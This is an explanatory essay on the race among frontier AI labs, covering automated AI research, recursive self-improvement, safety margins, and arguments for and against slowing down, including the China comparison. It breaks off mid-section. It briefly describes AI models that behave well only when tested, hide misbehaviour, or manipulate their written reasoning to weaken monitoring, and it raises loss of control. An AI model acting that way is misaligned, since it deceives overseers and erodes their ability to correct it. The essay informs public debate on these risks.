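# The race between frontier AI labs and whether safety work can keep pace with it

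## What the labs are racing towards

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. The best known are American. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, compete with them. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which let anyone download many of their models. All these companies are trying to build stronger models, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the current models already do much of the work of building the next ones. People inside and outside the labs disagree sharply about whether safety work can keep pace.

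### What they compete for

Customers are the most ordinary thing the labs are competing for. The market for AI coding tools alone is worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and a lab that paused would leave some of that money to its rivals.

Sales do not yet cover the cost of competing, so the labs also need investors. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, ahead of the roughly $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, but the company lost $42 billion that year (Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

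The labs spend much of the money on staff, whom they recruit from one another, and on compute, the specialised chips that train and run models. These chips rarely sit idle. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of chips going to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% over the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so total use barely changed.

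A less visible prize is the first use of each stronger model in research. A lab can use a new model on its own problems before any customer sees it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of research staff who were already working with a model called Mythos Preview. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model only in April, and then declined to release it to the public because of its skill at finding software flaws. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who study the automation of AI research, said in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) that many times labs had not deployed safeguards on such internal use. First use matters because a lead (how far one developer is ahead of the next, in months or capability) may then widen by itself, because the lab with the best model also has the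 best help in building the next one.

### From Good's argument to the present one

The idea behind this goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the same paper, Good argued that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

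The argument that a machine can design a better one doesn't establish how much better the new machine would be, or how soon it would arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, addressed this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which treats the explosion as a question about the growth that comes from reinvesting intelligence in making more of it. If each generation of machines gains half as much as the one before, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never exceeds 2, but if each gains 1.2 times as much as the last, the total grows without limit. Progress can also be very rapid when the gains stay equal but arrive at shorter intervals, such as after twelve months, then six, then three.

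Later writers revised Good's account of how an intelligence explosion would happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage quoted in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, expected human-level AI to take a long time and superintelligence to follow soon after. Good's version required a machine that could outdo everyone at everything, but the version now current in the labs requires only one that can do the job of an AI researcher. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) reports that many experts expect full automation of that job to set off an intelligence explosion, and adds that one could begin well before automation is complete. The number of automated researchers would matter as well as their ability, since a lab could run many copies in parallel and around the clock for as long as it had the compute (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026).

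Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that he saw a more than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### The research loop, step by step

For a modest aim, such as making a training program run faster, a researcher chooses the aim and defines success, and a model then writes the code. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems, up from low single digits before February 2025, though Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

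Next the model runs the experiment, monitors it for failures, reads the result and tries again. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise in this kind of work. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the same figure does not apply to real training runs. The comparison between models is more informative because the exercise stayed the same.

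Staff then build the changes that worked into the main training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the next model. Models help with this too, for instance by generating training data. When the new model is ready, staff use it in the research and give it tasks that its predecessor could not do. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led none of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26% by August, with about 30,000 agents (copies of the model that carry out tasks on their own) at work.

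The speed of the loop depends on its slowest part. If writing code takes half of a project's time and a model makes it instantaneous, the project finishes at most twice as fast, because the other half remains. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, as staff now produce code faster than people can review it. Even so, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the testing organisation METR estimates Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Research acceleration here means how many times faster AI capability advances because AI helps with the research, so it counts only the part of such a speed-up that comes from AI's help.

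### Partial automation and full recursive self-improvement

People still choose the aims in today's loop. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same, without needing anyone to set the direction. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement,' this physics professor calls* (2026) explains that some labs apply the term to any use of AI to help improve a model, and in that loose sense it has been going on for years. When reading an announcement, it therefore helps to check which meaning the company intends.

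Epoch AI's scale helps tell the two apart. It rates AI's role in each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5. At 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. Only at 5 is it "autonomous", with little or no human involvement. Anthropic's 26% figure is for work at the "leads" level, and about 90% of its research and development involves at least collaboration.

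OpenAI makes a similar distinction between an automated "research intern" and an automated researcher. In September 2026 it announced that it had built the intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Fortune (2026) reported that the automated researcher, planned for 2028, would set its own research questions.

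The central question is whether models can acquire that kind of judgement, and the evidence is mixed. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent gains come largely from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and that a computer can't check the choice of a research direction in this way. He cites an experiment in which AI agents were given research questions from unpublished papers that scientists had submitted to a 2026 conference. The agents designed and ran their own studies, and the scientists graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, taking in feedback and recognising when an approach had failed.

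Anthropic tested models' judgement on 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its staff showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. These results show that models improved, but they don't show that models match people, because the test used moments when people had erred. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time.

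Anthropic replies to the sceptics that most progress in AI is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, try again) and that models already excel at such work. It argues that partial automation would therefore speed up development a good deal even if models never acquired good judgement. The company thinks progress is unlikely to stall and expects gains to compound while people still set the direction, but it does not rule out a full loop of self-improvement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a Georgetown University workshop, describes lasting differences among outside experts over how far automation could go. Anthropic published its account days after filing confidentially to sell shares, and a claim to be near self-improvement can attract investors as well as alarm them.

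### Control and the safety margin

How to meet Good's proviso that the machine be docile is now studied in a field called alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers and users intend. Alignment is one part of safety engineering, which covers all technical work that lowers the risk from a model, including testing, monitoring, security and safeguards against misuse. A lab's frontier safety policy sets out in writing which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability.

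Above all, this work needs to prevent loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. The research loop could lead to this. Today's models misbehave on rare occasions, and Anthropic warns that if such a model helps build its successor, the faults could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood. People would have to catch the faults as they arise. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen this gap, because agents produce more work than people can check and staff lose their hands-on knowledge of the systems. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a lab can watch them continuously in a way that no human employee would accept.

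In the meantime, a lab relies on its safety margin, which is the time, effort and caution it keeps between what a model can do and what the lab knows how to make safe. A driver at night keeps a similar margin. If the headlights reach sixty metres, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can stop in under thirty, with about thirty to spare. At 90 it needs more than sixty, so the driver can no longer stop for something at the edge of the light. The road may be empty and the driver may get home without an accident, but the margin is gone. The driver gave it up to arrive sooner, perhaps because another car was close behind. Either slowing down or better headlights would restore it.

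### Two speeds

The margin therefore depends on whether safety engineering keeps up with capability, however fast or slow the race is. Automation could speed up both, since an automated researcher can also work on alignment, which OpenAI gives as one of its reasons for building one. But safety work may gain less. Chan and colleagues note that safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if models try to hide their misbehaviour, and what is hard to measure is hard to automate. OpenAI also says it cannot assume safety will keep pace.

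Competition speeds up capability work, because each lab wants to be first to have the stronger model and the research help it provides. It also discourages caution, because a rival may catch up during a month of extra testing, and compute used for safety experiments cannot train the next model. When each lab cuts safety work because its rivals might, the result is a race to the bottom. Competition can also improve safety when one lab's good practice pushes others to match it, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Pacing, or deliberately slowing capability growth without stopping it, would give safety work time to catch up, but a lab that does so alone risks its lead.

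People who accept much of this account still disagree about what the labs should do.

- **Build at the frontier to make it safe.** Developers who take the danger seriously should build the most capable models themselves, because they can best learn to control such models by working on them.
- **Stay ahead and do not slow.** The leading labs should press on, because a slowdown would let less careful or hostile rivals catch up.
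- **Slow down together.** The leading developers should pace their work jointly and verifiably, which Anthropic says it expects it would do if others at or near the frontier did the same.
- **Stop.** The labs should not build systems that can create their own successors, a project that the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Fortune is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

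## The case for building frontier AI in order to make it safe

OpenAI and Anthropic have long held that people who worry about advanced AI should be among those who build it. Critics often hear this as an excuse, but it rests on an argument with separate steps:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not any particular careful developer takes part.
2. The way developers build it changes how dangerous it is.
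3. Research on making AI safe requires the most capable models.
4. Careful developers should therefore be at the frontier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defined "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once.

Few people dispute that developers' choices affect the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that building AI does not carry a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. The developer's safeguards and tests determine whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon. Keeping control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well staff can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks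 wrong. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", but this claim is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

The argument also omits that a careful lab at the frontier is one more competitor, which speeds up the race. Such a lab lowers the risk only if the good it does outweighs the harm from that added speed.

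### From OpenAI's Charter to the essays of 2026

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AGI's effect on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise fits the argument, since if the aim is for a careful developer to build AGI first, it shouldn't matter which one does.

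In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI said that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. It argued that safety and capability therefore often had to advance together, though the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to increase. OpenAI also wanted to release gradually stronger models so that people could learn from mistakes while the stakes were low. It said developers would probably need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments.

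The blogger Scott Alexander was unconvinced. His Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil producer that doesn't regret pumping oil or plan to stop, yet intends to handle climate change very well at some unspecified date. He worried that a lab waiting for final proof of a crisis might never see it, and so would never have to change course.

Anthropic's founding team had earlier led the training of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the need to do safety research on frontier models is a major reason the company exists. It also acknowledges a difficult trade-off. Safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on models far behind the frontier. At first Anthropic tried to stay close to the frontier without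 advancing it. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally did not publish its capabilities research. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, includes a critic's allegation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and later dropped that restraint without acknowledging the change.

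OpenAI's position shifted as well. Euronews (2026) reported that the company no longer promised to step aside for a safer project, and the promise does not appear in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published that April. Altman wrote instead that no lab can ensure a good future alone, and that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Without the promise, the argument for having a careful developer at the frontier becomes specific to OpenAI.

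*An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains the company's current reasoning. Around 2017, OpenAI sought far more compute than it had planned to use because it saw no other way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. It now directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki stresses that OpenAI's reason for keeping up does not make a great acceleration the right choice for the research community as a whole.

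### Why weak models may not be enough

Anthropic's case for research access starts from the premise that safety research, like most science, depends on experiments. Engineers seldom find a machine's faults by thinking about it in the abstract, and Anthropic doubted that anyone could predict advanced AI's failures that way. It gave four reasons why the experiments needed large models.

The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. A model can't deliberately behave well during a test and badly afterwards unless it understands that it is being tested, so good behaviour from a weak model is little evidence that a strong one will behave well. Some safety methods also work well only if the model can reason well. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, and in debate, two models argue for different answers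 while a person judges.

Researchers also need to know how a method changes as models grow, so they need results from both small models and the largest ones. Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger. Paying to use another company's model would not be enough for much of this research, because researchers need the model itself to retrain it or study its internal workings.

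In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception. Slowing down to work on their alignment risks, he writes, would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what makes AI go right or wrong.

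The claim that safety methods come from capability advances has some historical support. Pachocki cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and was key to early AI assistants. He also cites chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a lab reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a problem. Researchers could not use this method until models reasoned in writing. But Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

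These examples do not show that safety research always needs the strongest model in existence. Some of it is better done on weak models. Anthropic, for example, planned to train harmful traits such as deception into small models so that it could study them safely, and said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm. The rest needs only a model strong enough to show the problem being studied. In 2023, Amodei's comparison was a reason to press on, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. If today's models are a gold mine, researchers can learn a great deal before anyone builds a stronger one, and Amodei now uses the point to argue for pacing.

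Research access also helps only if warnings come in time. In 2023, Anthropic described three possible scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system more capable than people, and developers must not build it. Careful labs at the frontier do the most good in the intermediate scenario, where their research could decide the outcome. In the pessimistic scenario, their job is to prove the danger and warn others. Anthropic cautioned, however, that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It compared people checking such a system to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. A lab might therefore recognize the danger only after building the system,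 when a warning may come too late.

### Getting rivals to copy good practice

Even if a careful lab made its own models safe, other labs' models could still be dangerous. Anthropic aims to address this through a "race to the top," in which labs compete to develop the safest models.

Hiring is the channel Amodei describes in most detail. When a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete so hard for staff. Fortune (2024) reported pay packages as high as $10 million for experienced researchers, and suggested that safety commitments were becoming a factor in where they worked. Its example was Jan Leike, who left OpenAI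 for Anthropic to do much the same job.

Customers and the media can sometimes exert similar pressure, according to Amodei. Publication instead makes good practice easier. If a lab publishes a safety technique, its rivals can adopt it without repeating the research, and if it publishes a detailed account of its models' risks, outsiders can oversee the whole industry better. Amodei compares the combined effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it needs no central direction, which he says is also why people underestimate it.

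In November 2026, Amodei wrote that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market forces to spread them. He was addressing a common misreading, that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. On this account, Anthropic does not have to win for its strategy to work. Amodei acknowledged "a real tension", though. The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He added that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

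Anthropic has at times seemed less willing to come second. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, one of which concerns its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled that better, but said in the same reply that he had repeatedly learned that the strategy is "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier.

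The writer and software designer Andy Matuschak had earlier objected, in *Anthropic*, that the company's 2023 statement ignored the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, which all favoured going faster, and did not explain why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei's account of hiring partly answers the second objection, though he is an interested party describing his own experience. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to seem a good fit may cite whatever practice Anthropic is known for, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

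Competition for recruits is also likely to spread some practices better than others. A rival loses little by publishing a risk report or adopting a technique that also improves its product. It has more reason to resist a practice that delays its progress by three months, because it would have to weigh losing a few recruits against its place in the race. Even if rivals did copy Anthropic's practices, Mowshowitz's main objection would remain. By leading, Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. If the "top" is not safe enough, the world may end up worse off despite the better practices, because it has less time before superintelligence arrives.

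### Spending a lead

A lab that is ahead can also pause for a while without being overtaken. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes how this might work if nobody can arrange a global pause in time. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the best company that does not. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research and, just before the others caught up, release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned. Alexander would have them pause late in the race, when AI on the brink of superintelligence could help with the research. He calls the plan dangerous, with many subtle points that the companies would have to get right, but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

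The length of such a pause depends on how fast the rival is moving, as an illustrative example shows. Suppose one lab is ahead by as much progress as either lab makes in six months. Call this a gap of six steps, with each lab taking one step a month. If the leader pauses, its rival catches up in six months. Now suppose AI's help with research makes both labs twice as fast. The gap is still six steps, but the rival takes two steps a month and catches up in three months. The time available is the gap divided by the rival's speed:

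*pause in months = gap in steps ÷ rival's steps per month*

The leader's speed matters only before the pause, when it can widen the gap. In the table, the labs start with the same six-step gap, and both continue for another six months before the leader pauses.

| Which lab doubles its speed | Gap when the leader pauses | Rival's speed during the pause | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 steps | 1 step a month | 6 months |
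| Both, immediately | 6 steps | 2 steps a month | 3 months |
| Only the leader | 12 steps | 1 step a month | 12 months |
| The leader immediately, the rival six months later | 12 steps | 2 steps a month | 6 months |

If only the leader speeds up, it takes twelve steps while its rival takes six, and the possible pause doubles to a year. This is the best case for having a careful lab in front. But the leader will also have built a stronger model than it would have at the old pace, so it may have more safety work to do in that year.

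The last row of the table applies if each lab's speedup comes from its own models. The rival then gets the same speedup six months after the leader, when it reaches the same level, so the lead stays at six months. If the leader's advantage spreads sooner, for example because it sells its best model or its methods leak, the lead shrinks towards three months.

The amount of safety work done in the pause also depends on the speed of safety research. If AI doubles that speed as well, researchers can do in three months what used to take six. If AI makes safety research only 50% faster, they can do in three months what used to take four and a half, so the leader has lost a quarter of the benefit of its lead.

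Real leads may be much shorter than the one in the example. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous author CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and believes alignment work in that time could greatly reduce the risk. If both are right, Anthropic's lead would provide less than a tenth of the time Amodei wants, and the company would need its rivals to slow down too to get the rest.

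### Would someone else build it anyway?

The case depends on the premise that powerful AI is coming no matter what a careful lab does. In a passage quoted by an online commenter, kouteiheika, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" and makes that bet conditional on powerful AI "coming regardless".

The premise that others will build frontier AI anyway is fairly strong when applied to a single lab. Several companies in two countries are close to the frontier, and some of their leaders worry little about the risks. If Anthropic left, these rivals could hire its researchers and take its customers. The field would also lose a lab that publishes safety research and has some influence on policy. Alexander complains that calls for careful labs to stop on their own include no plan for what happens if the race continues without those labs.

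The claim that others would build powerful AI anyway can mean that they would build it eventually or that they would build it just as soon. Only the first follows from the existence of other capable labs. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field, so the field would presumably have moved more slowly without Anthropic. If an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, even a few months would have some value. A defender of the labs therefore has to show that a careful lab's research and the example it sets are worth more than the time lost because it takes part.

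Amodei thinks a halt is both infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. Unlike the first reason, the other two would be reasons to build AI even if nobody else were trying.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the premise that nobody can prevent AI from being built: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that technologies develop in the direction of profit, and that regulation can change what is profitable. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The premise may still be true, but it warrants caution when it comes from a company that profits from building AI.

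The premise also becomes weaker when several labs rely on it. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded solely to build safe superintelligence, plans to raise capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic also present themselves as careful developers. If each of the three continues because the other two would continue without it, each is right about the others, but together they create the situation that each treats as given. The premise can support the conclusion that one lab would achieve little by leaving, but not that the labs would achieve little by stopping together or that governments could not make them stop.

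In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says he doesn't know whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has a greater responsibility to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it. OpenAI has accepted part of this in principle. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) suggests that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down, and calls on labs to share ways of reducing race dynamics.

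Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But if powerful AI is coming regardless, stopping would take one lab out of the race and leave the danger in place. Anthropic would then have to convince its rivals and their governments, using evidence it had gathered by building the models.

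## The case for staying ahead and against slowing down

Many people want the leading labs to keep up their pace without particularly trusting careful developers. Some fear that China would take the lead if American labs slowed down. Others think that delay is itself dangerous, or that the labs' warnings aren't credible. Politicians and commentators often treat these arguments as one, but each rests on different facts, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

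### The argument from China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case for staying ahead in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to act as billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. In the Gulf War, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 of its own troops. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He also thought a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel.

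He expected China to compete hard once its leaders took the technology seriously. It could build power stations faster than the United States and steal algorithms from American labs, whose security he considered very poor.

Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for the sake of safety. He thought the United States might have to delay by, say, six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe. A two-year lead would leave time for that, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all". He did not expect a treaty to solve the problem. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argued, because each side kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain that lead by breaking the treaty. He therefore wanted the democracies to secure their lead first and then offer China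 a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

The Trump administration has adopted part of this programme. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes its promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and the president's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. In November, the US government announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, though the two governments were also talking about AI.

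The United States has been inconsistent in restricting China's access to chips, and has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips there under certain conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. Sales on that scale might reduce the US lead more than a few months' caution at the labs would.

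### How large the lead is

The American lead in compute is very large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They used the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled them. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has bigger plans elsewhere. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of a newer Huawei chip at its own site in the region, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek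 reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

The American lead in capability is only a matter of months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models. The gap looked more like two months on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI's figure is the better guide because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public.

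The gap in hacking ability is similar. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 32.2% on a British and American government assessment, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But its successor, released in October, performed about as well as a model Anthropic had released in June, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). In July, AISI had estimated that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on such tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

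### Whether distillation closes the gap

Chinese labs may stay this close with so much less compute partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how the method spread from universities into Chinese industry. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered just as much.

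In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who trains open models, examined the figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He thought DeepSeek's share, only about 150,000 exchanges, would have a negligible effect on its next model. The other two labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected enough text to improve their models meaningfully. Even so, Lambert did not consider distillation crucial. The best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error, and another model's attempts can't replace its own.

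Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes similarly, from patchy evidence, that distillation can probably reduce the compute a lab needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The advantage may still build up over time. Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that a distilled model also gives its owner a better starting point for developing the next one.

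This dispute matters to the case against slowing down because a lab that advances mainly by copying cannot get far past the model it copies. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If the American official is right about distillation, that case is weaker, because Chinese labs would lose much of their momentum when American labs slowed down, and faster American progress would also speed up Chinese progress. A slowdown would help China more if its labs owe their progress mostly to their own engineering.

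### What a lead is worth

An eight-month lead would cover the six-month delay Aschenbrenner had in mind with only two months to spare, provided that China did not speed up. Someone who shares his view can reasonably say that the United States should widen its lead before using any of it for a delay. But his argument works only if someone eventually uses the lead that way. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed an American government that would put safety first, whereas the Trump administration had shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also doubt that China would do nothing while a rival acquired a decisive weapon, and note that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

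Critics of racing mainly reply that the leader may lose control of what it builds. If a superintelligence escapes human control, it makes little difference which country built it. They argue that a race makes losing control more likely because it leaves less room for safety work and encourages secrecy. Aschenbrenner could answer that the danger remains if the leader holds back alone and a more reckless rival builds the same system a year later.

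The case against slowing down depends on whether China would really race for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to it, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. Epoch AI is less sure, and sees signs of a stronger push towards advanced AI in China's latest Five-Year Plan. If China is not yet racing, American labs have more room to slow down than Aschenbrenner allowed.

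The disagreement is about how to weigh the danger of losing control of AI against the danger of China getting to superintelligence first. Nobody knows how much an American slowdown would change either risk, but suppose it made China 20 percentage points more likely to get there first and made loss of control, by anyone, 10 points less likely. The slowdown would then be worthwhile only to someone who considers loss of control more than twice as bad as a Chinese victory.

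### The danger of waiting

Another argument for speed does not depend on competition with China. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress can lower the total chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe, even if it raises the risk for a while.

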